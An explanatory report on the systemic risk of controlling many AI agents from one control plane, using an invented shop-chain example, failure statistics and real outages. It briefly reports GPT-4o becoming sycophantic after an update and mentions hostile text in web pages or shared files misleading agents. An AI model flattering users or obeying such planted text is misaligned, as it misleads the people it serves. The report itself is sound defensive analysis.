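# The risks of controlling many AI agents from one place, and how engineers reduce them

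## What a central controller of AI agents is and what it holds

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. Organisations with many agents increasingly store and change the agents' instructions, tools and access rights in one system. That system and the people who run it form a central controller, which the industry calls a control plane. The deployed agents it can change are its fleet. A controller lets a company repair or halt thousands of agents in minutes, but one bad edit or stolen password can also make them all fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure.

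In an invented example, a chain of 10,000 convenience shops has one purchasing agent per shop. One controller at head office controls all 10,000 agents. Each agent starts up every six hours, checks the stock, places an order worth $250 on average and stops. It may spend up to $2,000 on an order without human approval. Together, the agents place 40,000 orders a day, worth $10 million.

### The parts of an agent

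*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the program that runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back as new input. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model its tools, memory and other services. In one of the shops, for example, the model reads the stock figures and proposes ordering forty cases of water. The harness sends the order to the supplier and returns the confirmation to the model as text, and the model then works out whether anything remains to buy.

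The system prompt and a few settings around it make this a purchasing agent for a particular shop. The system prompt is a standing text that the model receives before each task.

| Part | In a shop's purchasing agent | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The neural network that proposes each order | With the model's provider |
| Harness | The program that runs the loop | With the provider or the company |
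| System prompt | "Keep three days' stock. Buy only from approved suppliers." | Agent store |
| Tools | Stock database, order forms, email | The list in the agent store, the tools themselves elsewhere |
| Permissions | Up to $2,000 an order without approval | Agent store, or the company's identity system |
| Credentials | Keys to the supplier accounts | Agent store, often in a separate vault |
| Memory | Notes on which suppliers deliver late | The platform that runs the agent |

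The agent store holds everything the controller can change about its agents. *Define your agent*, Anthropic's manual for a service on which customers store and run agents, describes a small record containing a name, a system prompt, a list of tools, a list of outside services, some packaged know-how ("skills") and the name of a model. The model itself stays with Anthropic. The record also includes permissions. The ready-made toolset allows every use by default, so unless the author changes this setting, the agent uses those tools without asking for approval.

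Credentials are the part most likely to be stored elsewhere. The sample code in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) passes a vault's identifier alongside the agent's definition, which keeps the secrets out of the definition. If the same administrators can open both, the separation adds little protection, and it makes sense to count the vault as part of the agent store. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* distinguishes agents that use the access of the employee they work for from agents that have their own. The shop agents have their own, so they would keep their access to the supplier accounts even if an employee left or logged off.

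The company keeps one system prompt, which all 10,000 shops share, and a short record for each shop with its address, spending limit and supplier accounts.

### Reading, rewriting, stopping and restoring

People speak of "control" over agents as if it were one thing. A controller has four powers, and they can belong to different people.

The power to read covers the stored records and usually the logs of what agents have done. Microsoft Agent 365, a product for managing all of an organisation's agents, keeps such records in a registry. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes entries that list each agent's owner, permissions, access to data and tools, and usage. Reading changes nothing in the fleet, but somebody who can read the example company's store knows every supplier account and how large an order can be before it needs human approval.

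Most of the risk depends on the controller's power to rewrite an agent. This power covers the system prompt, the tool list, the permissions and the choice of model. In OpenAI's *Agents*, the technical reference for stored agents, rewriting is a single operation, "update", listed alongside "create", "list", "retrieve" and "delete".

An administrator who archives an agent on Anthropic's service prevents new sessions (a session is one run of the agent), but sessions already under way continue. This hardly matters for a shop agent that finishes in a few minutes. However, OpenAI built its Agents API for agents that keep running for days, and such an agent would keep working long after an administrator had blocked new sessions. Taking away the agent's credentials stops it more effectively, since the supplier's site then refuses its orders even though the agent's loop may keep running.

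Restoring returns the agents' stored definition to an earlier state, usually through a version history. It doesn't undo what the agents have already done. If they ordered water yesterday, the delivery is still on its way, and anything they wrote into memory under the bad instructions may still be there.

### The path of one changed line

The write path is every step a change takes from its author, through the agent store, to the running agents. For example, a manager at head office who wants to cut costs might replace the line "Choose the supplier with the best delivery record" in the shared system prompt with "Choose the supplier with the lowest unit price".

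The manager's laptop sends the edit to the agent store as a request, along with a key that shows the sender may write there. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) describes this step on Anthropic's service, where one call replaces the prompt. The service has no built-in approval procedure and accepts any key that belongs to the customer's workspace. The store then saves the text as a new version, say version 8, and keeps version 7. If a colleague is editing the same record, an editor who includes the version number they last read gets an error if the colleague has saved a change first. The service skips this check if the editor leaves the number out. When two requests without version numbers change the same field, the later change replaces the earlier one and neither editor is notified.

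Version 8 doesn't affect any shop until something selects it, and services differ in how that happens. On Anthropic's, a program that asks for the agent by its bare identifier gets the newest version at its next session, while a program that names version 7 (engineers say it "pins" the version) stays on it. On Snowflake, a data platform that also hosts agents, the owner can mark one version as the default, and moving that mark redirects every request that names no version, according to the manual *Cortex Agent versioning*. On Salesforce, activating a version instantly replaces the old one and users never notice an interruption, according to *Deploy Your Agentforce Agents with Zero Downtime Using Agent Versions* (2025). Salesforce presents this as a convenience, and it is one, but it also means that the people nearest to the agent get no signal that it has changed.

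At the next session, the model receives the new line along with the stock figures, and the agent orders from the cheapest supplier. If the example company's programs do not pin versions and the shops start up at evenly spaced times, about 5,000 agents are using the new line after three hours and all 10,000 after six. By then they have placed 10,000 orders under it, worth about $2.5 million.

The sentence may also have unintended effects. In Nowicki's demonstration, an agent that sorts support tickets among four teams sorted 19 of 20 test tickets correctly with its first prompt. A new rule then required it to send any ticket that mentioned usage or rate limits to the platform team. Billing tickets also mention usage, and the number sorted correctly fell from four out of five to two out of five, while the other three teams' scores did not change. The test is tiny and the loss is only two tickets,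 but it is easy to see how a sensible-looking rule caused the errors. Switching the program back to version 1 of the prompt restored the billing score to four out of five.

Nowicki recommends that programs in production always pin a version and that the pinned number go through the company's normal review. Anyone can then write new versions without affecting those programs. This is sound advice, but it adds the file containing the pinned number, and every account that can edit that file, to the write path. An inventory that listed only the agent store would miss them.

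### Neighbours and borderline cases

Industry usage is looser than the definition above. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* defines the control plane as the system that deploys, operates, monitors and governs agents across an organisation. The agents do their tasks in a separate "data plane". IBM also counts routing incoming requests to suitable agents as part of the control plane. Routing is useful in a product, but managing agents and deciding which requests reach them are different kinds of influence that fail in different ways.

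An orchestrator, which is often itself an agent, hands out tasks at run time. In OpenAI's Agents API, a main agent can split a job among subagents that work in parallel, then combine their results. If the example company had an orchestrator that told each shop's agent what to look at first, a fault in it could send many agents on useless tasks. Once somebody switched it off, though, the 10,000 agents would have the same prompts, tools and permissions as before. The orchestrator could change these too, as a central controller can, if somebody gave it a tool that writes to the agent store, and a team that wants its agents to improve one another has a reason to do that.

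A monitoring dashboard displays information about agents but cannot change them. For example, the overview page in Agent 365 shows the number of registered agents, their total running time and signs of risk. A wrong figure there could mislead an administrator, but it would not alter any agent. However, the same administrators can also use Agent 365 to block or delete agents from its registry, and to allow or block a tool for the entire organisation. Blocking a tool changes the configuration of every agent that uses it. Agent 365 as a whole is therefore a controller, even though the actions that Pozin and Baroudi list do not include editing an agent's instructions.

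The model's provider is also a controller. It can change how all 10,000 of the example company's agents behave without opening the company's records, because it runs the model and often the harness. With the Agents API, OpenAI manages sessions and orchestration, condenses long histories and handles recovery from faults, while the customer supplies the tools and chooses where the agent's code executes. OpenAI also keeps revising the harness and gives customers versioned access. The service forms the system prompt by appending the customer's instructions to default base instructions. The provider can affect all its customers' agents at once, but its control is less precise than the company's, because it normally has no reason to decide which supplier a shop should use. A provider that also hosts the agent store, as Anthropic does, can change agents through the stored records as well as through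 the model or harness.

A less obvious system counts as a central controller if somebody can use it to change many agents without the agents' owners doing anything further. A shared library of prompts meets this test if agents load the text afresh each time they start, because whoever edits the library then controls them. If teams instead copy the text when they build an agent, later edits to the library don't affect that agent, and the library is not a controller. Some designs fall in between. On Anthropic's service, one agent can list others to which it delegates work. If the list doesn't specify a version, the service fixes the version that is newest when the list is written, and later versions aren't used until somebody updates the list.

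An automatic updater easily meets the test for a central controller because it replaces the harness on every machine where it runs, even if its operators don't think of themselves as controlling agents. If each user has to accept an update first, the updater controls only the machines of users who accept.

A website from which agents regularly fetch instructions is harder to classify. Its owner has no key to the agent store and cannot access any of its records. Yet if the stored prompt tells the agents to read the page every morning and follow it, the owner can redirect all of them with one edit. The page is then in effect a part of the system prompt that someone else maintains, so it seems right to call the site a controller. A page that the agents only consult for prices is not a controller by design, although hostile text on it might still mislead some of them.

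An organisation can own all its agents and still divide them among several controllers. Reid and colleagues use "singular governance" to mean that one organisation governs every agent and has unilateral reach over the whole. The example company has singular governance, and would still have it if it divided its shops among ten controllers, each with its own administrators, keys and fleet of 1,000.

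### How large such systems are

Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. That total covers all customers, so it doesn't show the size of any one fleet. Registering an agent also may not give an administrator full control over it. Agent 365 imports records of agents that run on other companies' platforms, and at launch the first action it offered on them was deletion, where the other platform supported it. By November Microsoft was giving imported agents identities in its own directory, which let an administrator revoke their access, and it expected to finish this work in December. A preview feature from November lets a partner firm or a large enterprise manage agents from one place across several tenants (the walled-off areas that separate one customer or subsidiary from another), so a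 single fleet can span more than one organisation.

The best figure for a single organisation is from November 2025, when David Johnson, who works on governance in Microsoft's IT department, said the company's tenant had more than 100,000 agents.

OpenAI (2026) introduced a comparable platform, Frontier, on 5 February 2026. It gives each agent an identity and explicit permissions, and the agents can run on the customer's machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's machines. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers, and Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* put the total at dozens of companies. OpenAI did not give the number of agents. Frontier also connects a customer's agents to one shared body of business knowledge, so a wrong entry there could mislead every agent that relies on it, even if no prompt changed.

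By mid-April 2026, users of GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, had built 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to an unnamed Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A named official, Jacob Glassman, publicly gave the round figure of 100,000 on 23 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), wrote on 26 June of "hundreds of thousands" of agents in the platform's first six months. The figure Graham (2026) reported on 24 September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, counts people rather than agents.

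Many of those agents probably do very little. The unnamed official also counted 1.1 million sessions, each a single use of one agent by one person, or about eleven per agent. Individual staff built the agents for their own work with a Google tool, and none of these accounts establishes that any administrator can rewrite them all. GenAI.mil is therefore good evidence of how fast agents multiply, but it does little to establish central control. Microsoft's internal count is better evidence of that, at least for the power to block and delete agents, and it is already ten times the size of the example company's fleet.

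## Why shared control makes failures larger

If one shop's purchasing agent stops working, that shop runs short of milk until head office fixes the agent. But head office cannot fix all 10,000 agents one by one if they stop on the same day, so shelves go empty across the whole chain. The danger of a shared controller therefore depends on whether agents fail together as well as how often they fail.

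### Four terms that people mix up

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system. Every shop agent loads its instructions from the agent store when it starts, so the store is a single point of failure. If the store goes offline at noon, agents due to start can't load their instructions, and by 6 p.m. every shop has missed an order. A second store that takes over when the first breaks would solve this.

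A common-cause failure is an event in which several parts fail together because of one shared cause. Suppose the manager's new line about choosing the lowest unit price sends every agent to a supplier that never delivers. The store is working correctly, and a second store would supply the same bad line. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that root cause. Here the root cause is the bad line and the coupling factor is the shared prompt. Engineers have no agreed definition of common-cause failure, but the 1980 definition that Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive excludes failures that spread from part to part. That exclusion is useful for agents because faults from the controller need different defences from faults that agents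 pass to one another.

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that they share the same weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that detects fraud with five specialised agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model consistently misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Giving each agent its own controller would not have prevented this, because all five would still share the base model's weakness.

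*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises the same worry about a design for managing investments, in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. If all the agents run on one language model, the paper warns, their apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". The paper sees this risk mainly in the step where agents judge one another's work, because the agents also call conventional optimisation programs, whose results don't depend on the model.

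Contagion is the spread of a fault from agent to agent. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The procurement agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. These later agents do their jobs properly, but they rely on the forecasting agent's false number.

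How far a fault spreads depends on which agents send messages to each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. Agents arranged as equals still completed 53% of their tasks, because the right information could reach them by another route, while agents in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. For the same paper, a language model annotated 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes.

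The shop agents don't send each other messages, so contagion is a small risk in the example company. The risk would grow if they shared a memory, because one agent's wrong note about a supplier could mislead the others. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, hostile text in shared files reached 60–80% of the agents over up to eight handoffs.

A central controller can be a single point of failure, and it gives the agents a shared dependency that they would otherwise lack. It also encourages monoculture, since one shared prompt is less work to maintain than many different ones. Central control does not by itself cause failures to spread from one agent to another.

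### The argument for systemic risk

*Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* defines systemic risk as the risk that an entire system or market collapses, and traces it to the links between institutions, through which one bank's failure brings down others. A fleet of agents can collapse even if the agents have no links to one another, because they are all linked to the controller.

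The argument that central control creates systemic risk has three premises: all the agents accept changes from one write path, that path sometimes carries a bad change, and the harm grows faster than the number of agents that fail together. If all three are true, central control makes the worst case worse even when the average number of failures stays the same.

A change made through the write path can reach every agent only if it alters something they all share. A mistake in one shop's record harms only that shop, and a program that pins version 7 of the prompt is unaffected by a bad version 8. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the share of the fleet that one fault or one stolen credential can affect. In the example company, the blast radius is 0.01% for a single shop's record and 100% for the shared prompt if no program pins a version. Even then, staff who notice and reverse a bad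 prompt within an hour can limit the harm to about 1,700 shops, because the agents don't all start up at once.

A write path sometimes carries a bad change. Nowicki's rule about usage limits looked sensible but made an agent worse at sorting tickets, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. How often this happens is much less certain. If the example company makes one shared change a day and one change in 1,000 disables the fleet, it can expect a total failure about every 1,000 days. If it makes ten changes a day of the same quality, the interval falls to 100 days. A company that edits its agents constantly therefore needs a much lower error rate per edit to be as safe as one that edits them rarely.

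The premise about harm is the weakest, because harm sometimes grows more slowly than the number of failures. If one agent leaks the company's price list to a competitor, another 9,999 leaks of the same list add very little harm. If every agent orders ten times too much water, the suppliers run out long before the company has bought ten times its normal amount.

Harm grows faster than the number of failures when the failed agents all need the same limited resource. If one shop runs out of milk, its customers can go to the next branch, but not if that branch has run out too. Similarly, healthy banks can take over the customers of one failed bank but not those of half the industry. For purchasing agents, the scarcest resource is probably the time of the people who repair them.

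*A simulation of the insurance industry* offers some support for this conclusion. It varied how many different risk models insurers used to judge their exposure to catastrophes. Over 400 repetitions, the variety of models had little effect on the total number of bankruptcy events but a strong effect on the number of very large ones. The insurers shared risk models but had no common controller, so the result is direct evidence about monoculture and applies to central control only by analogy.

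### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose each of the 10,000 agents has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 agents fail each day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3. A day with more than 25 failures happens about once every 150 years.

Now suppose that the only cause of failure is a bad change to the shared prompt, which also has a probability of 0.001 a day. The average is still 10 failures a day, but nothing fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 agents fail on the remaining day. A manager who looked only at the yearly average could not tell the two fleets apart, and one who looked at a typical month would choose the more dangerous fleet because it would show no failures.

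Most real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Let N be the number of agents, p the probability that a given agent fails on a given day, and r the correlation between the failures of any two agents. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two agents always fail together. The variance of the number of daily failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

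Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each agent adds p(1 − p) to the variance, plus r times that amount for each of the N − 1 other agents. With 10,000 agents, each one adds 9,999 of these extra terms, so even a tiny correlation can have a large effect.

| Correlation r | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

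A correlation of 0.01 would be very difficult to detect by comparing two agents, but it makes the standard deviation ten times as large. Testing a handful of agents is therefore a poor way to predict how the whole fleet will behave.

Fleets with very different risks can have the same standard deviation. Suppose the shops fall into 100 regions of 100 shops, each region depends on its own supplier website, and an outage of that website is the only thing that stops an agent. If each website has a 0.001 chance of an outage on any day, 100 agents fail together about every ten days, and the standard deviation is 32. It is also 32 if nearly all failures are independent but the entire fleet fails together about once in 270 years. The first company's staff deal with group failures routinely, but the second company's staff have never seen the disaster that could stop their whole fleet. It is therefore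 better to ask directly how many agents one cause can disable, and how often.

Shared control also affects repairs. Suppose a failed agent has sent so many faulty orders that its supplier locks the shop's account, and head office staff have to phone the supplier to reopen it. The staff can handle 50 failed agents a day. If agents fail independently, at an average of 10 a day, the staff finish with time to spare, and the chance of more than 50 failures in one day is practically zero.

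If all 10,000 fail at once, the same staff need 200 days to repair them, and the average shop waits about 100 days. Each shop normally orders $1,000 of stock a day, so the wait delays about $1 billion of orders. If the same 10,000 failures were spread over 1,000 days, at 10 a day, and each took a day to repair, they would delay $10 million of orders. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the average harm is about 100 times as large when they happen together. "The worst case grows even if the average does not" is therefore accurate for the number of failures but understates the harm.

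All this assumes that people must repair each agent by hand. If only the shared prompt is faulty, the controller can restore the old version for every shop, and the fleet recovers as the agents start up over the next six hours. The staff would still have to phone the suppliers about any locked accounts.

### What voting can and cannot fix

Engineers often deal with unreliable agents by having several do the same job and accepting the majority's answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for instance, proposes this as a better way to achieve reliability than improving each agent. It helps less when more of the agents' errors have a shared cause.

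Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, to estimate how often parts fail from a shared cause. Beta (β) is the fraction of a part's failures that have a common cause. A part with failure rate λ therefore has common-cause failures at a rate of βλ and failures that strike it alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ. The model assumes that a common cause always disables every part in the group.

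Suppose three agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If beta is 0.1, a tenth of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, which makes all three wrong 0.1% of the time. Each agent's separate errors, at 0.9%, produce a wrong majority in about another 0.024% of cases. The total is about 0.12%, about four times the figure for independent errors.

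Voting is still worthwhile in this example, since a single agent is wrong 1% of the time, but adding more voters soon stops helping. Nine agents with the same beta would still be wrong about 0.1% of the time, because the shared errors affect all nine. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about safety equipment. The common-cause term in their formulas is the same for every voting rule.

Agents that vote on a decision can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. For example, three agents that check an invoice against the same corrupted supplier list can all make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a study of agents that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the agents went through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule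 blocked 7.4%.

Beta is hard to estimate for agents. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of 0.5–5% for the logic units that process signals and 1–10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. An older checklist from 1987 goes up to 30% for the worst designs. These figures rest largely on expert judgement about industrial hardware, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe the scores in the IEC checklist as somewhat arbitrary. But their list of coupling factors includes the same software, procedures and operating staff, all of which apply to agents under one controller, so assuming a value near the bottom of the industrial range would be optimistic.

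The same model can describe the whole fleet. When failures are rare, beta is almost equal to the correlation r. If p is 0.001 and beta is 0.1, the company would see about nine separate failures a day and a total failure about once in 27 years. The model assumes that a common cause disables every agent. This is probably too severe for many bad prompts, which might affect only the shops that stock a certain product, but it is more realistic for a deleted credential vault.

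### When a controller is worth the risk

The comparison so far has held the average number of failures constant, but a good controller lowers every agent's failure rate. Its staff can test a prompt once and use it 10,000 times, repair a known weakness everywhere on the same day, and notice patterns that no single shop would see. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the controller removes root causes, which reduces both separate and joint failures, but it also adds a coupling factor. Whether shared control is worthwhile depends on how the harm grows with the number of agents that fail together.

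In this example, 10 of 10,000 agents fail independently each day without a controller. Adding a controller reduces these separate failures but occasionally makes all 10,000 agents fail together. One unit is the loss from having one agent out of action for one day. The table shows how rare the total failures must be for the controller to cause no more loss than it prevents, first if it prevents all separate failures and then if it only halves them.

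| How cost grows | Daily cost without a controller | Cost of one total failure | Break-even if it prevents all separate failures | Break-even if it halves them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the number of failed agents | 10 | 10,000 | One in 2.7 years | One in 5.5 years |
| With the repair queue (50 a day) | 10 | 1,005,000 | One in 275 years | One in 550 years |
| With the square of the number | 110 | 100,000,000 | One in 2,500 years | One in 3,400 years |

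If costs are linear, the average number of failures settles the matter. A controller that prevents all separate failures is worth having as long as total failures come less than once in 1,000 days, the point at which the average is again 10 a day. If costs are squared, total failures must be about 900 times rarer than that. (The daily cost without a controller is 110 in that row because it is the average of the squared number of failures, which equals the squared average, 100, plus the variance, about 10.)

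The squared rule is a common way to model accelerating costs, but it is too steep for this company. If one idle agent cost $1,000 a day, a total failure would cost $100 billion, which is more than the company's agents order in 27 years. The repair queue is a better guide because its cost comes from an actual limit on staff time. Even so, the company would need a level of reliability that it could not demonstrate from its own records. If total failures occur at random, two years without one would let the company be 95% confident only that they happen less often than about once in 240 days. Showing that they happen less often than once in 1,000 days would take more than eight years without one. The company would therefore have to base any claim that total failures are centuries apart on tests and on the system's design.

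The speed of recovery can change which row applies to the company. If it can restore the whole fleet within a day, it loses at most 10,000 units in a total failure, and the linear break-even, which is easy to meet, applies. If it has to repair agents by hand, the queue case applies. A controller that can change every agent quickly but restore them only slowly is therefore much less worthwhile than one that can do both quickly.

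The table still understates the losses of the fleet without a controller, because it assumes that separately managed agents fail independently. Ten thousand shops running their own agents might well choose the same model, and even different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose that 1% of failures in such a fleet came from a weakness that disabled every agent at once, and that each shop then had to wait its turn for one of the 50 daily repairs. The average daily loss would roughly double, from 10 units to 20. A controller that prevented all separate failures would then break even with one total failure in about 140 years instead of 275. It would have a further advantage if it could correct the shared weakness everywhere in six hours, which the separately managed shops could not do.

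## Faulty changes and loss of the controller

A controller can accidentally disable a whole fleet by sending every agent a bad change or by failing to respond. The most detailed public accounts of such failures come from companies that manage ordinary software from one place. They show how a bad change gets past the checks and why recovery can take far longer than the mistake itself.

### The CrowdStrike update

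CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike updates it with new releases of the software and with small content files that describe patterns of attack to look for. Like a system prompt, a content file changes what the program does without changing its code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash of July 2024 to a release five months earlier. That release introduced a new type of attack pattern with 21 fields, but the code that used the patterns supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every early pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.

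The checks missed the mismatch for the same reason. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had the wildcard in field 21. The first four patterns it sent to customers, in March and April, worked. A program called the Content Validator inspected each new file before release, but it was based on the definition, so it checked files as if the code would supply 21 values.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21. Falcon looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows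 machines.

CrowdStrike already released its software in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two releases behind. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), neither precaution covered content files, so even customers that had delayed every software release could not delay this file.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already loaded it. To recover on its own, a computer had to stay running long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed before they could. Staff then had to start each of these machines in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need that machine's recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques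 on 22 July. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

The shop agents would recover more easily from a bad prompt, because the prompt cannot stop the harness from fetching a corrected version at the next start. A bad update to the harness could leave the company in the same position as CrowdStrike's customers. It therefore makes sense to keep the program that fetches updates small and change it rarely.

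### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic for other organisations' websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model considers. In November 2025, Cloudflare generated a new copy of this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, a query used to build a file returned two sets of tables instead of one, which filled the file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software stopped with an error and websites across the network became unavailable.

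Nobody had edited the feature file or the software that failed, so a list of the people allowed to edit either would have left out the team that caused the outage. The example company would have the same problem if its list of approved suppliers came from a nightly database query, because anyone who could change the database would be on the agents' write path.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this didn't limit the harm because each new file went to the whole network, whichever part of the database had produced it. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. For a time, good and bad files alternated, so the network recovered and failed again, and staff suspected an attack. They became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, happened to fail at the same time. Engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and put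 an old one into the distribution queue by hand. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06.

### When behaviour changes and nothing crashes

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software that day. The file made the new version fail with errors. It also made the old version give every request a bot score of zero while it kept running, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors. With AI agents, quiet faults like this second one are probably more common than obvious ones, because a model can follow almost any text it receives.

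In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have done harm together. One of them rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement.

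OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version while others keep the old one, and the group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

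In a longer episode in spring 2026, customers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had become worse, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

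| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers, but users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things |
| A line in the system prompt limiting the length of responses | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

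Anthropic lowered the default deliberately, as a trade-off that it announced to users and later judged to be wrong. The bug was an ordinary programming error, but human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The prompt line passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

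At Cloudflare, an automated test detected the November fault three minutes after the first customer errors, whereas Anthropic took between four days and five weeks to undo its three changes. Software can count the errors a crash produces, but somebody has to judge an answer to notice that it is worse. Users also complain about good versions, and when Anthropic began investigating in early March, it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look vague and inconsistent.

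Even when someone judges every answer, a small decline in quality takes many observations to confirm. Suppose 90% of the shop agents' orders are sensible and a new prompt lowers this to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to compare about 1,800 orders placed under each prompt. A test group of 300 agents places that many in a day and a half, but someone would also have to decide which orders were sensible, which may not be clear until the stock has sold or spoiled. If the prompt stopped agents from ordering at all, a handful of missed orders would be enough to reveal the problem.

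### Staged release and cells

In a staged release, the controller sends a change to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Since the crash, CrowdStrike has sent each of its content files to larger and larger groups of computers, with a waiting period after each step. The example company might send version 8 of its prompt to 300 shops for a day, to 3,000 for another day and then to all 10,000.

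This greatly limits the damage from an obvious fault. Suppose version 8 stops every agent that loads it, and the company notices after two hours. By then, about 100 of the 300 test agents have started up. Without stages, about 3,300 agents would have done so.

A fault that affects only some agents may not show up in the test group at all. If it affects a fraction f of agents, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen test agents has it is

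1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 300 test agents, the chance of seeing a fault at least once is about 95% if it appears in 1% of agents, but only about 3% if it appears in 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a fault requires 3/f test agents, where f is the fraction of agents in which it appears. For the rarer fault, that is 30,000 agents, three times the size of the fleet.

A fault in 0.01% of 10,000 agents affects only one shop, so this is less worrying than it sounds. Staging tends to catch faults that affect many agents and miss those that affect few. It offers much less protection if a rare fault does serious harm, or if a fault is rare during the test and common afterwards.

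Monitoring must also detect the fault when it occurs. If it detects only a third of the agents with the fault that affects 1% of agents, the chance of finding that fault in a test of 300 agents falls from 95% to 63%. The formula also assumes a random sample. If all the test shops are in cities and none sells fuel, the test won't reveal a fault that affects only shops selling fuel.

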